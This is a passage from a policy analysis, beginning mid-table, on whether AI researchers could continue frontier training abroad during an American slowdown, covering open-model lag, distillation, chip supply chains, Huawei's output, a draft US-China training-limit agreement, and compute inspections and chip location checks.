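| Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
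| Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The longer lag on private questions suggests that public scores overstate how capable open models are, probably because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, also finds closed models more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. But he was surprised that the leading closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers had. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that when the model came out in October, it scored 55 on one widely used index, above GPT-6 Astra's 53 and just below Claude Opus 5.5's 58.

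The lag is short partly because a follower can train on a leading model's answers, which is usually called distillation. Epoch AI guesses that this could reduce the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Distillation also doesn't take much data, since about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

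The two hundred researchers could do the same, because the law in the example lets American companies keep selling their existing models. But they could copy only the models on sale. Epoch AI concludes that laboratories with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the very frontier, and Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening.

The Chinese record is therefore good evidence that a team with few chips can follow a few months behind the frontier, but much weaker evidence of what such a team could do after an American halt. A team four months behind could presumably reach the old frontier about four months after the halt, but it would then have to make further progress with nobody to copy.

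The Gulf has the opposite problem, with plenty of money and planned data centres but few people who have trained a frontier model. Its best-known attempt at one is Falcon 180B, which Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released in 2023. It was one of the strongest open models of its time, but the institute has not kept up with the leading laboratories since. Epoch AI still describes the United States and China as far ahead of everyone else.

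That doesn't prove that chips are useless without researchers, because the Gulf doesn't have many chips yet. The institute trained Falcon on about 4,000 chips rented from Amazon, and none of Stargate UAE was running in mid-November 2026. Stargate UAE won't provide a test either, because OpenAI, its expected user, would bring its own methods and staff. The Gulf would be a good match for the two hundred researchers, because they have the experience it lacks.

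xAI started with neither chips nor staff. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 with about a dozen researchers and engineers, many of them from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google. By 2025 it had enough of both to train Grok 4, so a well-funded newcomer needed only a little over two years to reach the largest scale. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for the compute they used, which suggests that xAI found it easier to buy chips than to catch up on methods.

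A relocated group would be unlikely to match xAI's speed. xAI was building in the United States, where it needed no export licences, and its founder could raise billions of dollars. The group would have more experience of frontier training than xAI had at first, but less money and less access to chips.

Amazon's example also suggests that chip counts alone are a poor guide to how advanced a company's models will be. Amazon owns far more chips than Moonshot, but in Raschka's comparison its open model Ergo was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is weak evidence, because Amazon may have used only a small part of its compute on Ergo.

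### The case for talent

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than four hundred AI researchers, and more of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success. But most AI research needs far less computing power than a frontier cluster provides, so the survey is weak evidence about people who want to train the largest models.

A better argument is that researchers from a leading laboratory have knowledge it never published, such as how to keep a very large run from failing. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The estimates range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to tenfold a year for the whole process, and the lowest at frontier scale is 2.5-fold a year. If the laboratory's private methods were six months ahead of public ones, the researchers could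 train a frontier model with roughly a third to two-thirds of the compute a team using public methods would need.

That is a big advantage over other newcomers, but it would not make up for a tenfold shortage of chips, and it would fade. Epoch AI points out that a small group of academics with only limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories also released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. If methods spread that easily without anyone changing jobs, researchers probably won't be the scarcest input for long.

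Scarcity can also encourage efficiency. DeepSeek trained R1 with an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI used for o1, although the o1 figure is close to a guess. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the hardware used to develop 36 pretraining improvements adopted in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that about half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. A quarter needed hardly any computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic.

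These figures understate what the work took, because Barnett counted only experiments in the published papers and left out failed attempts and most later tests on large models. The requirements are also growing. If the trend continues, the typical improvement will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. But the two hundred researchers could probably rent that many easily, so Barnett's study seriously weakens the case that chip controls alone would stop algorithm research.

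Epoch AI usually answers that rich laboratories can copy an efficient method too, which leaves the gap between rich and poor unchanged. It adds that laboratories with a lot of compute developed many of the most important innovations, including modern language models and reasoning models. The point about copying matters much less in a slowdown than in a race, because if the rich laboratories have stopped, a poor one can undo part of the slowdown just by continuing to improve. A more relevant answer is that a better method still needs a large training run to produce a frontier model.

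The last argument is that investors will pay for the chips if the team is good enough. This happened with xAI, but money doesn't always get chips sooner. Epoch AI estimates that a developer spending less than $30 million on compute can rent it almost at once, while one spending between $30 million and $1 billion has to buy chips, which takes negotiation and time. At $1.50 to $3 an hour, $30 million pays for about 4,600 to 9,300 H100s for 90 days. That is enough for at most 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a sixth of the estimate for Claude Opus 4. The researchers might raise billions within weeks and still wait a year or more for their chips, unless an operator had a large cluster free.

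### When AI systems do the research

Research labour has so far meant people, but laboratories increasingly use AI models to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, and those models need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding work by AI grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Technical workers surveyed by the evaluation group METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's researchers reported a factor of about four, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably too high.

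In their model, the number of effective AI researchers equals the compute that runs them multiplied by a factor for the AI model's capability. A laboratory that lost nine-tenths of its chips would therefore also lose nine-tenths of its AI researchers. If AI did all the research, labour and compute for experiments would both fall to a tenth. Research effort would also fall to a tenth, whatever the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, so it would no longer matter much which of Whitfill and Wu's estimates was right.

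The relocated team would also need capable models. If the researchers had to leave their laboratory's weights behind, they could subscribe to an American model, but its developer could cut them off, perhaps on government orders like those Anthropic received in June. Otherwise they would have to use an open-weight model.

A team using an open model instead of a closed one might need 3 to 11 times as much compute to get the same amount of research labour. In early 2026, open models were on average 8 points behind closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Older estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues imply that each extra point is equivalent to having 16 to 35 percent more AI researchers for the same compute. The 3 to 11 range is rough because these estimates combine two studies of different tasks and older models.

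For some work, more copies of an AI researcher may not help at all. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the possibility that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers could not replace one genius. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into many tasks that depend on one another, some of which only humans can do. Better models leave fewer of these human-only tasks, so a team with weaker models would depend more on its human researchers and gain less from adding chips to run more AI researchers.

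As models improve, a small group of emigrants with the chips could do more. The two hundred researchers might direct AI systems that did the work of thousands. A host country with a large cluster and a good open model would also need them less. Keeping researchers at home would then do less to prevent leakage, and withholding chips would do more.

However, withholding further chips could fail if AI research began to speed itself up without more staff or compute. A laboratory abroad could then keep accelerating its research with the chips it already had. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate the recent gain at 9 percent per point, based on Anthropic's probably exaggerated factor of four, but they think the effect is growing.

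The elasticity would matter again in that case, because more efficient software could let more AI researchers run on the same chips, while the compute for experiments stayed fixed. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, the fixed compute would limit the acceleration unless each discovery also made the next one sufficiently easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible. If it is above 1, a large cluster already running in a host country could be enough.

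## How the answer changes with which governments slow down

So far we have assumed that only the United States slows down and that any other government might host the work. If more governments slow down, the two hundred researchers will have fewer places to go, and the remaining hosts may have no one to buy chips from. The table sets out four cases.

| Who slows down | Compute left outside (H100e) | Who controls its supply | Likeliest way for the work to continue |
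|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 9 million, including 3.2 million in China | mostly American chip companies | renting from a foreign operator, or using a US laboratory's foreign site if the law allows it |
| Britain or one EU country alone | nearly all of the world's 32 million | American chip companies and hyperscalers | training on foreign clusters, as before |
| The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | somewhat under 9 million | Huawei, for any new chips | using clusters already running in other countries |
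| The United States and China | up to 5.8 million | the two governments, with help from Taiwan and other suppliers | using a hold-out country's clusters, or a hidden one |

### The United States alone

Chinese laboratories already want more chips than they have, so the researchers would mostly have to look for computing power among the 5.8 million H100e outside the United States and China. American companies supplied most of these, and the US government could stop further deliveries to a host country within days.

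It would have to choose to do so, though. For now, the researchers could set up a company in Norway and use it to buy the best chips without a licence or rent chips already installed in Malaysia. Leakage in this case therefore depends at least as much on American politics as on the number of chips abroad.

If one country slows down alone, foreign competitors can also catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of AI much smarter than people. The Chinese company's progress wouldn't count as leakage, but it would weaken the slowdown even if no American emigrated.

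### A country with little compute

Suppose Britain bans large training runs and no other country does. The largest British site with a published estimate is Google's at Waltham Cross, which has 0.4 percent of the world's compute. Even using every chip there, a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take about nine months. Anyone in Britain who wants to train at that scale in a reasonable time already has to use clusters abroad. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London but can use its American parent's data centres.

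If a British ban covered only chips in Britain, training runs on chips abroad could continue. If it also covered people in Britain who control a run remotely, the company would have to move the staff in charge of training, but few or no chips. Most of the halted work could therefore restart within weeks. Some researchers would change jobs rather than move abroad, so a British slowdown might still have a small effect. A typical EU country would be in much the same position, at least until the planned AI gigafactories open.

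Countries like Malaysia and Norway matter more as possible hosts. If either refused, the researchers would lose one of the few foreign data centre sites large enough for them, Nusajaya in Malaysia or Narvik in Norway. The Netherlands has little AI compute, so it would be a minor loss as a host, but it is home to the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips.

### The United States and the chip-making countries

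An AI chip has two main parts. The logic die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it supply data fast enough to keep it working. Separate factories make the die and the memory, and a packaging plant joins them on a base containing thousands of very fine wires. The table combines details from Scher and colleagues with Epoch AI's account of the companies involved.

| Country | What it supplies | Alternatives |
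|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic dies, and packages chips | very few at the same quality |
| Netherlands | ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | none |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung make HBM | Micron, an American company, and Chinese makers that are just starting |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron, DISCO and others make tools to etch, coat, thin and cut wafers | American companies for some tools |

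The supply chain is even narrower than the table suggests. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC makes most AI chips using versions of a single process, which probably only two or three plants can run. An embargo by Taiwan alone would stop most new AI chips from reaching a host country.

American export law already covers many of these goods, so the other governments would mainly add enforcement. They could inspect shipments, prosecute smugglers and stop their companies from servicing machines abroad, a step the Netherlands and Japan refused to take when the Biden administration asked.

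Even so, some chips and parts would probably get through. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports allegations that Huawei used front companies to buy more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Huawei and other Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, just before American controls took effect. If the five governments debated an embargo for a year before imposing it, host countries would have time to stockpile too. Some useful suppliers are also outside the five countries, such as Austria's EV Group, which makes machines that bond wafers together.

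An embargo on new chips doesn't stop owners from using the chips they already have. Scher and colleagues put the life cycle of an AI chip at only a few years, but owners replace chips partly because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. If they couldn't buy newer ones, they could keep using the old chips until they failed.

If a tenth of the chips at Nusajaya failed each year and the owner couldn't replace them, the site would still have the 370,000 H100e needed for a run of GPT-6 Astra's size for a little over four years. If a fifth failed each year, it would have enough for about two years. These failure rates are only illustrations, but at either rate an embargo would take years to make the largest foreign cluster too small for such a run.

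Better algorithms could more than make up for chip failures. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a cluster that lost a tenth of its chips over a year could do work that would have required a cluster 2.7 times its original size a year earlier.

### What China could supply by itself

If the other big suppliers took part in the slowdown, a host country that wanted new chips would have to get them mainly from Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, with the power of 23 million H100s. Measured by computing power, Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or about 6 percent at the end of Epoch AI's ranges most favourable to Huawei.

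Memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI's breakdown for 2026 shows how much of the output still depends on foreign HBM.

| Memory used | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The stockpile should run out this year. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Even that may be too high. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source.

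In a slowdown, whether Huawei makes enough chips for frontier training matters more than how it compares with Nvidia, which matters most in a race. On paper, Huawei does make enough, since its 2026 output is more than twice what a training run of GPT-6 Astra's size would need to finish in 90 days.

In practice, training on these chips would be much harder. Half of them have slower memory and are designed for one stage of serving users. Huawei's software is also far less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. However, in an earlier analysis, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to be able to train on domestic chips at extra cost if they had to.

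Analysts disagree about whether Huawei can catch up. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that it can't and that US export controls should stay. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Huawei has no access to ASML's most advanced machines, so its manufacturing partner can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can. Huawei plans to make up for this by stacking layers of logic, but its first AI chip built that way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship a similar design with finer circuits.

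Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* forecasts that China's AI chip industry will stop depending on foreign suppliers in 2027 or 2028. It cites Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips, which grew almost 14-fold between late 2023 and late 2025. But many of the chips sold in that period contained dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so the revenue is weak evidence that China can make them alone.

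Both forecasts could be partly right, because a country can become self-sufficient while making far fewer chips than its rival. In Epoch AI's own optimistic scenario, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be well below Epoch's forecast for Nvidia in 2028, but several times the 2.6 million at the top of the range needed to keep pace with the 2026 frontier. Withholding chips from China could therefore work reasonably well for a few years, but it looks like a poor basis for a slowdown that has to last a decade.

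### The United States and China together

If China also slowed down, the slowdown would cover about 82 percent of the world's compute, and hosts could no longer turn to Huawei. Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement for this case. Under it, the two countries would lead a coalition open to all others and limit the size of training runs.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| up to 10²² FLOP | no approval needed |
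| between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed methods |
| above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | banned |

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low by current standards. GPT-6 Astra's training run was about a thousand times larger, and DeepSeek-R1's was four times larger. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and better methods will make models of a given size more capable.

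Members would have 120 days to find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and put it in a facility open to inspection. Private owners could keep their chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a developer using them would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, even at 50 percent utilisation with 8-bit arithmetic. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

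The draft also bans research into better training methods, because otherwise models could keep improving without bigger training runs. This ban would make algorithm research on small models illegal in every member country. Under an American law alone, that research is the goal the two hundred researchers could most easily pursue abroad.

Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking tools to countries that stayed out. They could add sanctions and, if a country seemed to be building superintelligence, take stronger action to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every government to join under this pressure. They think a US-China deal without enforcement elsewhere would last only until the next-closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years.

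The researchers would then need a host country that had refused to join the slowdown and already had a large cluster, or they would have to hide. If Malaysia were that host, they might be able to use the cluster at Nusajaya for several years before too many chips failed, provided that nobody cut its power or bombed it.

### What inspectors could confirm

Inspectors could confirm the location of declared chips without new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe counting the chips during visits and using cameras to check that none leave.

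It is harder to confirm that a known cluster isn't doing a banned run. In one method, similar to an audit, the data centre's owner keeps a record of every job, and inspectors rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust. The owner then has to show that the unexplained chip time is too little for a violation.

A stricter limit on the size of runs requires more complete records of computer use. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 800,000 H100-hours at 35 percent utilisation. A cluster of 100,000 H100e has 216 million H100-hours available in 90 days, so its owner would have to account for more than 99.6 percent of them to rule out a run of that size. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, accounting for about two-thirds would be enough.

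Inspectors could avoid some of this work by slowing the links between groups of chips enough to rule out large training runs. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology. They also describe a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside each AI chip and check its work. Engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, then add it to existing chips. Most other methods in their survey need years of development.

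Undeclared chips are the hardest to deal with. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100e. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. A hidden cluster of 9,000 H100e could complete 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, which is 24 times the limit but about a sixth of the estimate for Claude Opus 4. A secret group could therefore easily break the agreement but would have trouble matching even a 2025 frontier model. It could do better by training for longer or by linking several hidden sites.

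### Chip location checks

A location check could help inspectors tell whether a chip has left the country that bought it. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer within five milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Repeating this from several servers can narrow down the area.

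AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that location verification gives only a chip's rough position and doesn't show what the chip is computing. The check also relies on a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

If Washington had cut off a host country, these checks would help it find out whether chips sold to the country's neighbours were ending up there, but they would be no help if the two hundred researchers rented chips in Malaysia that had never moved.

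Nellis and Martina report in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* that Nvidia has already built a version of the location verification technology. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the checks, says prototypes work on H100s. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, has called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

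American law doesn't yet require any of this. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year after passage to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), the mechanism could be a location check, regular audits, or statements from American owners that they still had their chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects that an owner could move chips out of sight before a scheduled audit. The criticism seems fair, and the draft US-China agreement is meant to avoid the problem by letting members demand additional inspections.

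The act could pass soon. Lawmakers were considering it and two other chip bills for the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills, presumably the same three. Even if the act became law this month, its requirement would apply only to chips exported or transferred afterwards, so most of the chips already abroad would remain unchecked.

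China may resist such technology in its data centres. Its cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether the company's chips contain backdoors for the United States, and Nvidia denies that they do. A joint agreement would require both governments to trust the technology.

### The US-China talks of 2026

The two governments have begun to talk about AI but have announced nothing like the draft agreement. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*).

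They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the only specific commitment the next day, saying both sides wanted humans involved in any major military decision that used AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this will work.

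None of these accounts mentions a limit on training runs, a count of chips or inspections. Bessent also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead over China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. For now, an assessor should assume that an American slowdown would not include China.

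### Objections to a wider slowdown

Enforcement would be expensive, especially with a limit as low as 16 H100s. The world has about 32 million H100e, and inspectors would have to cover universities and small companies as well as a few hundred huge sites. Scher and colleagues reply that the coalition could start with the largest data centres and work down, and that nuclear inspectors already monitor more than 700 facilities. A limit of 10,000 H100e would be far cheaper to enforce and would still stop the researchers from openly reproducing most 2025 frontier models, but they would remain free to do algorithm research.

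The agreement would also give a few people a lot of power. The United States and China would initially be the only members of its governing council, each with a veto, and member governments would track AI researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but argue that the present course is worse, because a private company that built superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of it. They also suggest keeping the new powers narrow and open to scrutiny. Their argument will persuade mainly those who expect superintelligence fairly soon. It offers little to smaller countries, which would have to follow rules that two great powers had written.

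Each government that joins also makes staying out more profitable for the rest. If Malaysia were the only host left, it could charge the researchers almost anything, and a Gulf state with an empty campus would be tempted to host them too. The coalition's main answer is to supply chips to members and deny them to countries that stay out. That should work on a country that still needs chips for its data centres, but Malaysia already has a large cluster. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons shows that such pressure can work but can also fail. It has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea did so after leaving.

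Finally, withholding chips could help foreign chipmakers grow. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200s they may legally buy because they are trying to build up their own supply. Epoch AI thinks the shortage gives Chinese labs a reason to help Huawei improve its software. Huawei had also been exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt before it shelved its sales abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

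Supporters of export controls reply that China would build its own industry anyway, and that restrictions on memory and lithography machines are the main reason Huawei is so far behind. Epoch AI's production figures support the second point. But an embargo by the United States and its allies would leave Huawei as almost the only seller to every country outside the group. An agreement that included China could avoid this, because inspectors would monitor Huawei's factories as well as TSMC's, and the two governments could limit how many AI chips both companies made each year.
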